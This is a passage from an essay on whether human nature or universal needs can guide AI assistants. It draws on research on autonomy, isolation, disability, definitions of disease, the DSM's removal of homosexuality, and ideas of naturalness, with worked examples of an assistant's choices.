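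This is good evidence that cooperation is widely admired, but the standard for a positive finding was low. One passage was enough to count a society as approving of a behaviour, even if many of its members disagreed or it mattered little to them. Curry and colleagues didn't find all seven values in every society, though a missing value might mean only that no anthropologist had written about it. They also didn't test whether societies give the values the same importance, and expected that they would not. Relative importance matters when values conflict, for example when people who admire both bravery and returning favours have to decide whether to join a raid on a neighbour who once helped them.

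### Needs that stay the same while satisfiers vary

The usual way to reconcile universal needs with cultural differences is to say, as Doyal and Gough do, that needs are the same everywhere and only the things that satisfy them vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suspicion that needs are only desires that society has come to expect people to satisfy, since people once regarded refrigeration, central heating and internet access as mere wants and now often call them needs. Doyal and Gough could reply that a family living far from any farm needs safe food as much as its ancestors did, and now requires a refrigerator to keep it safe.

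That is convincing because we can check whether food is safe without asking what anyone expects. The defence is much weaker when we can identify the need only through the practices that supposedly satisfy it, because a defender can then describe whatever a society does as meeting the need.

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco (*Rethinking the Value of Choice*, 1999). Some children chose which puzzles to do, and others were told that their mothers or the experimenter had chosen for them. White American children solved the most puzzles when they chose for themselves, while Asian American children solved the most when they thought their mothers had chosen. This looks like evidence that autonomy matters less to some people. Self-determination theorists can answer that autonomy means acting willingly, and that a child who trusts her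 mother may willingly do what her mother picks.

The answer is fair, because the theory has always distinguished autonomy from independence. It also has some support from a 2003 study by Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues of 559 adults in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Those who followed their culture's practices because they agreed with them had greater well-being than those who did so under pressure, whether the practices were individualist or collectivist. But once autonomy can include having one's mother decide, it is much less clear what an assistant should do to support it.

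Consider a young woman whose parents want to arrange her marriage, and who asks an AI assistant for help. What the assistant should do depends on how its designers define autonomy:

| What autonomy requires | Whether an arranged marriage can meet it | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses her own husband | No | Help her look for one herself |
| She can refuse any man her parents suggest without serious penalty | Yes, if she really can refuse | Find out whether she can, and help her if she can't |
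| She willingly lives in a way she agrees with | Yes, if she agrees with the custom | Help with whichever marriage she agrees with |

The definition in the top row is clear enough to follow, but it counts everyone who is content with an arranged marriage as deprived. The evidence for that is mixed. Xu Xiaohe and Martin Whyte (1990) surveyed 586 women in the Chinese city of Chengdu and found that those who had chosen their husbands were happier with their marriages. Pamela Regan and colleagues (2012) found no difference in love or satisfaction among 58 Indian Americans, about half of them in arranged marriages. That sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, and families who arrange marriages in America may be more willing to let their children refuse.

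The definition in the bottom row is the easiest to call universal, and self-determination theory uses something close to it. This definition rules out forcing her into a marriage. In most other cases, though, an assistant applying it would find out what she agrees with and help her do that, which is hardly different from following her considered preferences. The assistant could also meet this standard by talking her into agreeing with her parents.

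The ability to refuse a marriage is a better standard, because it gives definite guidance and the assistant can't meet it just by changing how the woman feels. But some families think a daughter has no right to refuse, and they could point out that deferring to superiors is on Curry's list of values that people approve of around the world. A designer can reasonably overrule them on the grounds that parents have no right to force a marriage on anyone, but that is a moral judgement and doesn't come from the surveys. The surveys also don't help much if the woman is free to refuse but her parents would never speak to her again if she did. She would then have to give up some autonomy or some relatedness, and she needs both according to self-determination theory.

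## People who differ from the norm

People who share a culture also differ from one another, and a list of needs can be wrong about many of them even when every item on it is true of nearly everyone. Suppose that a list contains ten needs and that each holds for 95% of people. If having one need makes a person no more or less likely to have another, the share of people who fit the whole list is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

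If each of ten needs applies to 95% of people, and the needs vary independently, then all ten apply to about 60% of people (0.95¹⁰). A system that provided for all ten would get something wrong for about 400 million of a billion users, although it would be wrong about any single need for no more than 50 million. With twenty needs, the share of people to whom all of them apply falls to about 36% (0.95²⁰).

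Traits tend to go together, which can change these figures a great deal. If the same 5% of people were the exceptions to every item, 95% would fit the list however long it was. If each item had a different 5% as its exceptions, only half of people would fit a list of ten, and nobody would fit a list of twenty.

When traits are correlated, the same number of mistakes can fall on fewer people. The average is still 10 × 0.05, or half a mistake per person. With independent traits, the 40% of people who don't fit the list are exceptions to only 1.25 items on average. Now suppose that nine people in ten have all ten needs, and that the tenth has a 50% chance of lacking each one. Every item still holds for 95% of people, and about 90% fit the whole list instead of 60%, but about half of what the system provides to the rest is wrong for them.

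Designers can make a list fit more people by making its items more general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of recreation, which everyone may need, though one person is satisfied with music and another only with walking in the mountains. The general item applies to both, but it doesn't help a system decide what to offer either.

How much a mistake matters depends on how the person differs. Some people have unusual wants that harm nobody, such as wanting to live alone. Others have conditions, such as deafness, that may or may not be disadvantages. A few have dispositions that lead them to harm other people.

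### The woman who is content alone

A woman who is content living alone doesn't refute the claim that humans are social animals, because that claim is about the species as a whole. But an assistant serves her in particular, so it has to find out whether she is worse off without company.

Psychologists distinguish between isolation (having little contact with others) and loneliness (feeling that one has less contact than one wants). She is isolated but not lonely. Isolation seems to be bad for people even when they don't mind it. Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues (2015) combined 70 studies that followed about 3.4 million people for an average of seven years. Isolated people were 29% more likely to die during that time, lonely people 26% and people living alone 32%. Andrew Steptoe and colleagues (2013) studied 6,500 people in England aged 52 and over. After they adjusted for people's backgrounds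 and existing health problems, isolation still predicted death but loneliness did not.

So her contentment doesn't prove she is safe. But many isolated people are ill, poor or bereaved, and statistical adjustments probably don't remove all the effects of this. Few of them probably chose isolation, and choice seems to matter. Netta Weinstein and colleagues (2023) had 178 British and American adults keep diaries for up to 21 days. On days when they spent more time alone, they felt lonelier and less satisfied, but also less stressed. The bad effects shrank or disappeared when they had chosen to be alone, and people who generally spent more time alone were not lonelier overall. Three weeks of diaries can't show what decades of living alone do to someone, but they are evidence against assuming she must be unhappy.

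An assistant could use the generalisation about company as a starting guess. Suppose that 5% of people do well without close company, and that 90% of them say they are content when they live alone, as do 10% of the people who need company. If the assistant knows only that the woman says she is content, the chance that she really does well alone is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

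A second, independent sign of the same strength, such as years of good health and good spirits, would raise this to 81%. The starting figure should probably be higher than 5%, because people who do well alone are more likely to live alone. Whatever the starting figure, the assistant should rely less on what is true of humans in general as it learns more about her.

If isolation does slightly raise her risk of dying, she can accept that risk, as mountaineers accept theirs. The assistant can tell her about the risk and suggest giving a neighbour a key in case she falls, but it has no good reason to keep trying to find her friends.

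### Thresholds and disability

Nussbaum sets a minimum threshold for each of her ten capabilities, which she thinks society should help everyone reach. *Disability and the Social Contract* (Silvers and Stein, 2007) describes how she applies this to three children. Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. She loves pretty dresses, dancing to music in her wheelchair and returning her parents' hugs. Jamie, who has Down syndrome, is witty and likes the Beatles. Nussbaum's nephew Arthur, who has Asperger and Tourette syndromes, understands the theory of relativity but seems unable to learn social skills. Nussbaum would give each child enough help to reach the thresholds, or to get as close as possible, even if this costs far more than other children's education and they never repay it.

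A list of this kind protects people who can't say what they want. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay writes that her daughter Sesha cannot speak and has few ways of refusing anything, and that the people who look after her can't be sure how much she understands. A system that acted only on stated preferences would do very little for Sesha.

Setting a minimum for a fully human life has the unpleasant implication that anyone who never reaches it does not live a fully human life. According to *Human Nature*, Nussbaum's work allows for three thresholds: one for living a human life at all, one for a fully human life, and one for a good human life. Having human parents is not enough to pass even the lowest threshold.

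Glackin (2016), in *Three Aristotelian Accounts of Disease and Disability*, objects that a single standard for all humans makes disabled people inferior examples of humanity. He compares this with Aristotle's view of women as deformed men. Many Deaf people, who capitalize the word to identify as a community, don't regard themselves as hearing people with something missing and find the suggestion insulting. Nussbaum defends a single list of capabilities because she thinks a separate list or a lower threshold for disabled people would be dangerous, giving governments an easy excuse not to meet expensive goals. She also thinks a single list treats disabled people as individuals and not as a lower kind of human. Glackin replies that regarding them as inferior examples of the same kind is no better.

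Both worries seem right, and a designer can respect both by separating what society owes people from how good their lives are. We can say that a government owes every deaf child an education in a language the child can use fluently without claiming that hearing people live more human lives. Begon's definition of disability fits this approach. In her view, people are disabled when they have restricted access to opportunities that justice entitles them to have, and departing from the species norm does not matter in itself.

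This would not remove the practical danger that Silvers and Stein describe. Once cochlear implants could give deaf people some access to sound, others began pressing them to use implants instead of sign language interpreters. People may also have to work hard or endure pain to become more typical, and many who had surgery to look more normal did not find it worthwhile. Nussbaum wants people to be free to refuse such help, but others may blame them for refusing. An AI system that scored its users on each capability could put this pressure on them every day.

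### Disability as mere difference

Elizabeth Barnes, a disabled philosopher, defends the mere-difference view, which holds that disability makes people different but doesn't by itself make them worse off. *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (Barnes, 2016) contrasts this with the bad-difference view, which holds that disability would greatly reduce people's well-being even if nobody discriminated against them.

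A person can depart from the species norm without being disabled. Lim (2018) quotes Barnes's example of the swimmer Michael Phelps, whose arm span is three inches longer than his height and whose muscles produce unusually little lactic acid. Barnes instead counts a physical condition as a disability if the disability rights movement seeks justice for people who have it.

Her view is less extreme than critics often suppose. She accepts that disability can involve pain and limitations that no social reform would remove, and that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not. She compares disability with pregnancy, which is exhausting and sometimes painful. Maternity leave makes pregnancy easier to combine with a career, and people can support it without thinking that women are worse off than men.

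Barnes relies heavily on what disabled people say about their own lives. She cites evidence that non-disabled people are bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are, and she thinks the past treatment of gay people shows how badly a majority can go wrong when it ignores what a minority says about itself. One objection is that disabled people may have adapted to their circumstances. People's reports can be misleading. Glackin notes that people in Kerala, which had the highest life expectancy in India, complained of ill health far more than people in Bihar, which had the lowest. But Barnes points out that anyone who dismisses disabled people's satisfaction as adaptation has already assumed that disability is bad, and could dismiss gay people's satisfaction in the same way.

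Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue that disability reduces people's good options even where there is no prejudice. Their example is that a hearing person can learn sign language, but a deaf person can't listen to classical music. Barnes answers that Scrooge has more options than Bob Cratchit without having a better life, and that Deaf people have valuable experiences which hearing people overlook. Others reply that disabled people can reach the same goods in other ways, as when a blind woman enjoys Mozart instead of paintings.

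In *Disability, Options and Well-Being*, Crawley argues that some defenders of the view that disability is neutral are inconsistent. They say that losing options does no harm to people who still have enough, yet they count it as a benefit that disability brings new options, such as joining the disabled community or working peacefully in a noisy place. If the first claim is right, new options do no good to people who already had enough. Defenders could drop the claim about benefits, since they only need disability to be neutral. But they would still have to explain why extra options don't improve a person's chance of finding something that suits them especially well. Crawley accepts that this would show only that disability has a disadvantage, not that disabled people are worse off overall.

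Chronic pain is a more serious difficulty. Forsdyke (2025), in *Well‐Being, Pain and the Mere‐Difference View of Disability*, points out that a person's disability can consist of pain. Someone whose pain is 9 out of 10 has no more access to disability culture than someone whose pain is 2 out of 10, so greater pain doesn't bring greater benefits to offset it. People with chronic pain also disagree about it. LaSpina, an activist, says she is proud to be disabled, pain included, while another sufferer, Nadelhoffer, would do anything for a treatment, even one that shortened his life. Forsdyke concludes that disability is too varied to call all of it mere difference.

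In *Replies to Commentaries*, Barnes (2020) explains that her theory covers only physical disability. She doubts that it extends to depression, because for many people, feeling unhappy is part of being depressed. She also thinks that a person's testimony is sometimes a symptom of their condition, as when a person with anorexia insists that her diet is healthy.

An assistant should not assume that a Deaf user wants to hear, or that a user in severe pain is proud of the pain. It can offer the Deaf user captions and the user in pain information about pain relief, and either can decline.

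### Dispositions that harm others

Barnes observes that psychopathy involves lacking empathy and emotional engagement with other people. She doesn't think society should accommodate psychopathy the way it accommodates depression, but she thinks people with harmful disorders should be able to get treatment.

Suppose a man with psychopathy enjoys using charm to cheat widows out of their savings, and asks an AI assistant to help him. This disposition may be as much a part of his nature as kindness is of other people's. The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that natural selection keeps a small number of such people in the population, because cheating gives them a reproductive advantage as long as cheats are rare. An assistant that provided whatever suited his nature would have a reason to help him.

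The assistant should refuse to help the man because he would harm the widows, and this moral limit doesn't come from his nature or from the typical human's. A supporter of human nature as a target could instead say that the man has a defect of the will, in Foot's sense, so the assistant should follow the human standard rather than his own. This also leads the assistant to refuse, but the reason is doubtful, because Sesha also falls short of the human standard for practical reasoning and that is no reason to restrain her. The widows would also still lose their savings if 95% of people were like the man.

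The limit applies to what he does to others, so he still has a claim to food, sleep and medical care. Poker might satisfy him if he mainly enjoys outwitting people, but if he enjoys ruining them, no harmless activity will satisfy him. Treatment might change him, but if he doesn't want it, the best argument for it is that it protects other people, not that it fulfils his nature.

Designers would also have to be right about which dispositions are harmful. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder, and many people thought gay people were a danger to others. A disposition can offend people or seem strange to them without harming anyone.

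### Needs that depend on traits

One way to repair a list of needs is to replace "humans need X" with "people with trait T need X". Doctors do this when they give insulin to people whose bodies don't make enough of it. This helps most when the same people have many unusual needs. If the one person in ten who differs in many ways also has a recognisable trait, a system can use a different list for that group and avoid most of its mistakes.

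However, each added yes-or-no trait doubles the number of groups. Ten traits produce 1,024 groups and thirty produce more than a billion, so a system with a billion users would have fewer than one user per group on average. Researchers can avoid this problem where they know which few traits matter, as they do for insulin, but they know much less about which traits determine how much friendship a person needs.

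Psychological traits are also hard to establish. No blood test or scan can confirm depression, as Barnes points out, and constant fear may be a disorder in a quiet suburb but a normal response in a war zone. Being content alone is an easier trait to use, but a system that concluded that people who have it don't need company would be deferring to what people say they want. Conditional needs also require the same moral limit as before, since "people who enjoy cruelty need victims" has the same form as the rule about insulin.

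### Each person's own nature

The other way to fix the standard is to judge each person by their own nature. The philosopher Soran Reader held that needs rooted in common human nature have no special moral importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she found it understandable for public policy to concentrate on widely recognised needs, but an assistant with one user doesn't have the same reason to do so.

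In *Cognitive disability, misfortune, and justice*, Jeff McMahan (1996) applied a standard of this kind to people with severe cognitive impairments. He argued that their condition is not a misfortune in the relevant sense, because their lives can be good relative to what their inborn capacities allow. This avoids calling Sesha a failed example of a human. But McMahan also concluded that others don't owe such people duties of justice, which is close to the excuse that Nussbaum feared. If a person's own capacities set the standard, a government can meet it while spending little on the people with the most limited capacities.

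A standard based on inborn capacities also leaves out what people become. Glackin discusses Tanner Sack, a character in China Miéville's novel *The Scar*. A court punishes Tanner by having tentacles attached to his chest. People from a floating city capture the ship taking him to a penal colony and force everyone on board to serve the city, but they treat Tanner as a free and equal citizen. He finds that the tentacles are useful for maintenance work under the city, and pays for gills and webbed fingers to do the job better. By the standard of his inborn nature he is badly damaged, but he is happy with his new body and life. Glackin concludes that Tanner should be the judge of his own life, and that other people should usually be the judges of theirs.

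That brings the individual's nature close to informed preference. The two can still differ if a person's nature includes facts about what harms her. Someone with anorexia may know everything a doctor could tell her and still not want the food she needs. Sesha can't have an informed preference about her medicine, and a version of her who could understand it would be a very different person, but whether the medicine helps her doesn't depend on her understanding it. In both cases, harm explains what the system should provide, so nobody has to decide whether the need for food is more a part of a woman's nature than her fear of eating.

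If a person's nature is instead her temperament and deepest commitments, the best evidence for it is what she chooses after trying the alternatives and thinking about them. The contented woman knows what company is like and has preferred solitude for years. Serving her nature in this sense would be almost the same as serving her informed preferences, and would have a similar weakness. If a chatbot made a sociable man solitary over ten years, he too would have a solitary nature, and by this standard the chatbot would be serving it well.

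## Normal function as a standard in medicine

Doctors already use a standard much like the one proposed for AI. They decide whether someone is ill partly by comparing their body with how human bodies normally work, and much of their treatment aims to restore normal function. Doctors have applied this standard to millions of people, so its record is some evidence of how a standard based on human nature would work for AI.

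### Boorse's definition of health

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, gave the standard its best-known exact form. He starts from the ancient idea that "the normal is the natural" and tries to state it without making any value judgement. His definition has four parts:

1. The reference class is the group with which doctors compare a person, namely humans of the same sex and age group.
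2. A normal function of a body part is what the part typically contributes, within that group, to survival and reproduction.
3. People are healthy if every part of them is ready to perform its normal functions, when the occasion arises, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below typical efficiency.

Boorse counts only low functional efficiency as disease, so a marathon runner's unusually efficient heart is healthy. He admits that the cutoff is a matter of convention. He also adds a clause about environmental damage, because otherwise a harm that nearly everyone suffers, such as lung irritation from polluted air, would count as normal.

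The definition explains a good deal of medical practice. Someone who can't make insulin has a disease, but someone who can't make vitamin C doesn't, because no human can. A disease can also be useful, as cowpox was to people who would otherwise have caught smallpox. Boorse also answers Hull's objection that species have no fixed nature. Species change over long periods, but a doctor treating pancreatitis can rely on the patient having a pancreas near the stomach. When a trait has several common versions, as blood group does, he counts them all as normal. By that rule, adults with and without lactase would probably both be healthy.

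Normal function is more definite than most accounts of human nature, but it gives no reason to provide anything. Boorse insists that calling a condition a disease doesn't imply that anyone should treat it. Doctors also provide things, such as contraception, to people who have no disease.

The standard of normal function also doesn't help in choosing among improvements beyond the norm. Treatment always aims to bring people up to the norm, but improvements beyond it lead in different directions, since nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter their body allows. Boorse concludes that ideals of this "positive health" are "not discoverable, but only advocable". A designer who wants AI to help people flourish, as well as keep them from falling ill, would have to choose among such ideals.

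### Choosing the comparison group

Suppose that 50-year-old men average 100 on a test of liver function, with a standard deviation of 10, and that doctors diagnose disease below 80, two standard deviations under the average. A heavy drinker who scores 70 counts as diseased. But if heavy drinkers average 75, with the same standard deviation, and doctors compare him only with them, the cutoff drops to 55 and he counts as healthy.

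Nobody would accept the second verdict, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, points out that Boorse can't exclude heavy drinkers as a comparison group for having diseased livers, because his definition is supposed to determine which livers are diseased. Boorse says that a reference class must be a natural class with a uniform functional design. But diseases occur in nature too, people with the same genetic syndrome can be very uniform, and if "design" means what is in the genes, it includes Huntington's disease.

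Kingma then adds sexual orientation to Boorse's list of classes. A gay man functions normally compared with other gay men, but compared with all men he has a disease by Boorse's definition, because his attractions interfere with typical reproductive function. Boorse accepts that homosexuality is a disease in this sense, but denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment.

Boorse could reply that medicine simply uses age and sex to define its comparison groups. Choosing to build with wood instead of concrete reflects values, but "wood" is still a factual term. Kingma grants this, but then the definition can't settle whether homosexuality is a disease, because the choice of groups has already settled it. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) objects that her charge of circularity demands too much of a method. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) supports her with the example of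 low bone density in children, where doctors adjust the comparison group using what they already believe about health.

Kingma seems to be right about disputed cases, but her argument matters little for pancreatitis, which is a disease under any comparison a doctor would seriously propose. The designer of an assistant also has to choose a comparison group for the contented woman who lives alone. She is unusual among adults but typical of people who like solitude, and a survey can't determine which group the assistant should compare her with.

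### Adding harm

The psychiatric theorist Jerome Wakefield thinks a disorder must be harmful as well as abnormal. According to *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?*, his definition requires that a condition harm the person by the standards of their culture and result from an internal mechanism's failure to do what it evolved to do. In *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, Wakefield describes the ordinary concept of disorder as "failure of biologically designed human nature". Because he defines function by evolutionary history, his account also faces the difficulty of finding out what mental mechanisms evolved to do.

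Wakefield has a little red spot on his abdomen, where a tiny blood vessel grew in the wrong direction. This is a dysfunction, but he denies that it is a disorder because it does him no harm. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, replies that dermatology textbooks list this kind of spot as a disease. Medicine also recognises diseases that people never notice. Pathologists find mild emphysema in perhaps half the population, mostly without symptoms. Boorse would keep harm out of the definition of disease and let people add it for particular purposes, such as deciding what insurance should cover.

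Boorse has the better evidence about how doctors use the word "disease". But a harmless spot gives an AI system no reason to act, so its designers would have to make harm a criterion whichever definition they started from.

Dysfunction may not be a necessary condition for offering help. Childbirth is a normal process, yet its pain is a good reason to offer an anaesthetic. Wakefield (2014) accepts that doctors relieve normal pain, but treats this as an extra task they take on because they have the skills. An AI assistant that helped only with harmful dysfunctions could not help a woman with the normal pain of labour.

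The best argument for keeping dysfunction as a requirement for disorder is that it protects people whom their society dislikes. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) mentions "drapetomania", a disorder that some nineteenth-century doctors attributed to enslaved people who ran away. Slaveholders could easily have said that running away was harmful by their culture's standards, but it would have been much harder for them to show that some mechanism in the runaway's mind had failed. However, this protection works only if people can judge dysfunction without the same prejudices, and psychiatry's treatment of gay people suggests that they often can't.

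### The removal of homosexuality from the psychiatric manual

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, or DSM, which lists the conditions it considers mental disorders. The first edition (1952) classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second (1968) as a "sexual deviation". According to Drescher, the psychoanalyst Sandor Rado greatly influenced American psychiatrists at the time. Rado held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that homosexuals had a phobia of the other sex caused by inadequate parenting. The diagnosis therefore rested on a claim about human nature. Much of the evidence came from patients, who had often sought treatment because they were unhappy.

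Researchers who studied other people got different results. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, list the main evidence. Alfred Kinsey's surveys found that 37% of men had some homosexual experience. Clellan Ford and Frank Beach showed that some societies did not prohibit homosexual behaviour and that other animals engaged in it. Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more disturbance among the gay men.

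Hooker's study was the smallest of these but bears most directly on the diagnosis. Psychiatrists had claimed that all gay men were severely disturbed, and even a small group of healthy gay men was enough to refute that. Evidence that homosexual behavior is common or occurs in animals is less direct, because common conditions can be diseases, as tooth decay is, and animals do many things that would be alarming in a person.

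Gay activists brought this research to the Association's attention by disrupting its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. At the 1972 meeting, the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" about the discrimination that gay psychiatrists faced from their colleagues. Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who chaired a subcommittee on the question, attended a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists and left wanting to help them.

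In the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), Spitzer proposed that a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes distress or is regularly associated with some general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality in itself did not qualify. The only other ground for the diagnosis was that gay people did not function heterosexually, the way society considered best. But if falling short of the best were enough, Spitzer wrote, the diagnostic manual would also have to list celibacy, racism and vegetarianism ("unnatural avoidance of carnivorous behavior"). He denied that removing homosexuality from the list of disorders would mean declaring it normal or as valuable as heterosexuality.

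On 15 December 1973, the American Psychiatric Association's trustees voted to stop classifying homosexuality in itself as a mental disorder, with 13 in favour, two abstaining and four absent. Time's *An Instant Cure* quotes the psychiatrist Charles Socarides, who objected that "male and female are programmed to mate with the opposite sex" and appealed to two and a half billion years of evolution. Judd Marmor, who supported the change, said that calling homosexuality in itself an illness was a moral judgement.

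Socarides and his allies demanded a referendum of the whole membership. The APA Foundation's *APA official ballot for amendments referendum* records 5,854 votes for the trustees' decision, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions, so 58% of those who took part supported it. Kihss (1974), in *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*, reported 17,910 eligible voters, which puts turnout at about 56%, not the quarter that some opponents claimed. Opponents, who had asked for the referendum, also complained that a vote can't decide a scientific question.

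The psychiatrists were not really voting on whether a mechanism had failed, which a vote can't show. Wakefield reports that Spitzer never reached a settled opinion about whether a dysfunction causes homosexuality. Spitzer thought that, with birth control widespread and overpopulation a worry, people increasingly valued sexual relationships more for mutual satisfaction than for reproduction. He reasoned that gay people could have such relationships, so their orientation did them no harm apart from the harm caused by oppression. In his 1981 paper *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, he wrote that the issue was "a value judgment about heterosexuality, rather than a factual dispute about homosexuality".

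Boorse complained, and Wakefield agrees, that Spitzer counted social disapproval as a harm when discussing other sexual deviations but ignored it when discussing homosexuality. The 1973 decision was a compromise that replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were unhappy about being gay. Critics later asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. The Association dropped the last version of the diagnosis in 1987.

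Wakefield's reference to cultural standards is a problem here. In a society that regards childlessness as a disaster, many people would say that homosexuality is harmful. Designers who define harm by local opinion could therefore repeat psychiatry's mistake. If designers had built a health assistant from the 1968 manual, they could have believed they were putting no values into it, but it would have told gay users that they had a disorder.

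### Daniels on what a health system owes people

The philosopher Norman Daniels uses normal function for a purpose that Boorse avoided, which is to decide what health care society owes people. He supplies the missing reason by adding a value premise about equality of opportunity:

1. Disease and disability reduce people's functioning below the species norm.
2. This narrows the range of life plans that they could reasonably pursue.
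3. Society ought to protect people's fair share of that range.
4. So society ought to provide health care that maintains or restores normal functioning.

The third line is an explicit bridge premise. The species norm limits the duty. Daniels distinguishes health needs from conditions that people merely don't want, according to *Daniels, Just Health, introduction, chapters 1–3*, a set of notes on his later book. A health system can therefore treat a burned face without having to provide cosmetic nose surgery to everyone who wants it.

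One worry is that this standard gives old people too little care, because they have fewer plans ahead of them. Daniels, in *Justice between Age Groups*, replies that the range of opportunities should be relative to age. He imagines prudent people dividing a lifetime's health care between their own youth and old age. They would want to keep some for when they are 80. This is a good reply, but it shows how much the standard depends on judgements about fairness that biology doesn't supply.

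Basing the duty on opportunity but limiting it by normal function creates a further difficulty, because people can lose opportunities without having any disease.

### Two short boys

David Allen and Norman Fost described the best-known example in 1990, and Daniels has discussed it at length. Johnny and Billy are both 11, and doctors predict that both will grow to about 160 cm. Johnny's parents are of average height, but a brain tumour has left him deficient in growth hormone. Billy has normal hormone levels and very short parents. Growth hormone injections could make either boy taller.

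On Boorse's definition, Johnny has a disease and Billy doesn't, so only Johnny has a claim to treatment under Daniels's standard. But if being 160 cm tall limits Johnny's opportunities, it will limit Billy's in the same way, since classmates who tease short boys do so regardless of why they are short.

Daniels admits that this is a hard case and defends the line mainly on practical grounds. People with very different values can usually agree on what counts as a disease, whereas a duty to make up for every natural disadvantage would have no obvious limit. He doesn't claim that the line always matches what people owe one another.

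That defence is weaker if doctors can't tell which side of the line a child is on. *Short stature in childhood* says that most short children are essentially healthy, and that hormone tests often fail to distinguish an isolated deficiency from unexplained shortness. Johnny's tumour makes his case clear, but many children fall somewhere between the two boys.

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for some children like Billy. The children had to be more than 2.25 standard deviations below the average height for their age and sex, and unlikely to catch up. If heights follow a bell curve, this covers the shortest 1.2% of children. For an adult man the cutoff is about 160 cm, so Billy would be close to it. The approval allowed the manufacturer to market the drug for this use, but it didn't settle whether anyone had to pay for it.

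The treatment increases height modestly. Relias Media's *HGH Therapy in Normal but Short Children* summarises a 1999 study by Hintz and colleagues of 121 short children without a deficiency, who received the hormone for two to ten years. Among the 80 who had reached adult height, boys were on average 5.0 cm taller than doctors had predicted, and girls 5.9 cm. Such predictions are uncertain, so a placebo comparison is better evidence. In 2004 Leschek and colleagues reported a placebo-controlled trial in which treatment added 3.7 cm, but they had adult heights for only 33 of the 68 children. Billy might therefore reach 164 or 165 cm after years of injections, though a gain in height doesn't show whether a child's life went better.

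Because the cutoff is based on rank, about 1.2% of people will fall below it however tall people become, as long as heights still follow a bell curve. If short people are worse off mainly because others are taller, treatment moves the disadvantage to someone else. If they are worse off because of prejudice, as Barnes argues is true of much of the disadvantage of disability, it would be better to reduce the prejudice, which would help both boys.

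Whether an assistant is advising Billy's parents or Johnny's, it should ask whether the boy's height is making his life worse and whether the injections would help. Johnny's deficiency matters to the answers because the hormone also affects muscle, bone and metabolism, and children who lack it generally respond better to treatment. His diagnosis is therefore a reason to expect a greater benefit, but it doesn't make his height more morally important than Billy's.

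### Why evolution did not do it already

In "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg proposed a more general way to use biological facts as evidence. They were interested in enhancements, such as drugs that improve memory. Evolution has had a very long time to adjust the human body, so anyone who proposes to improve on it should first ask why humans have not already evolved that way. They describe three kinds of good answer:

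- **Changed trade-offs.** A trait that was too costly for our ancestors may be affordable now. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a hungrier brain could have been fatal in a famine, but most people in rich countries could easily feed one.
- **Differing aims.** People want things besides descendants, so there is no mystery about why humans did not evolve to be infertile on request.
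- **Limits on what evolution could reach.** Natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be an advantage. A smaller appendix may be more likely to become inflamed, so selection could have kept the organ even if people would be better off with none.

If none of these answers applies, the proposed improvement probably has a hidden cost.

Suppose a company develops a pill that lets people get by on four hours of sleep a night. Our ancestors could do little in the dark, so they had less to gain from staying awake than people with electric light. This changed trade-off counts in favour of the pill. But sleep also seems to help the brain store memories and the body repair itself, and electric light hasn't changed that. An assistant should therefore be wary of recommending the pill until researchers have followed its users for several years.

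The heuristic can't replace such research, because people who want to sell a pill can easily invent a story about changed trade-offs. It also doesn't define improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg base their definition on people's values, and then use evolution to estimate whether a change will meet it.

Someone who made natural sleep the goal would have to object to a pill that let people sleep less, even if trials showed that people who took it stayed healthy, remembered as much as before and enjoyed the extra hours. Bostrom and Sandberg would have no such objection.

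## "Natural" as a legal standard for food, crops and animals

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ideas about naturalness in public and political debates* (2015) examines what people mean when they call a technology natural or unnatural. The Council is a British body that studies ethical questions in biology and medicine. Its staff reviewed 20 years of media articles, parliamentary debates and reports from campaigning and scientific organisations, and sorted uses of "natural", "unnatural" and "nature" by whether they expressed a value. They also looked at advertising rules, public opinion research and the Council's earlier work, appointed a resident poet, and held one meeting with experts and another with members of the public.

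"Natural" was much the commoner word and was usually neutral, whereas "unnatural" often meant that something was wrong. Organisations representing scientists hardly ever used either word to express approval or disapproval. The Council found five accounts of naturalness:

- Neutral or sceptical: naturalness has no strong link with value.
- Wisdom of nature: evolved processes deserve trust, and new technologies are risky.
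- Natural purpose: the functions or essences of living things determine what is good for them.
- Disgust and monstrosity: some technologies provoke revulsion or horror.
- God and religion: some technologies go against a divine order.

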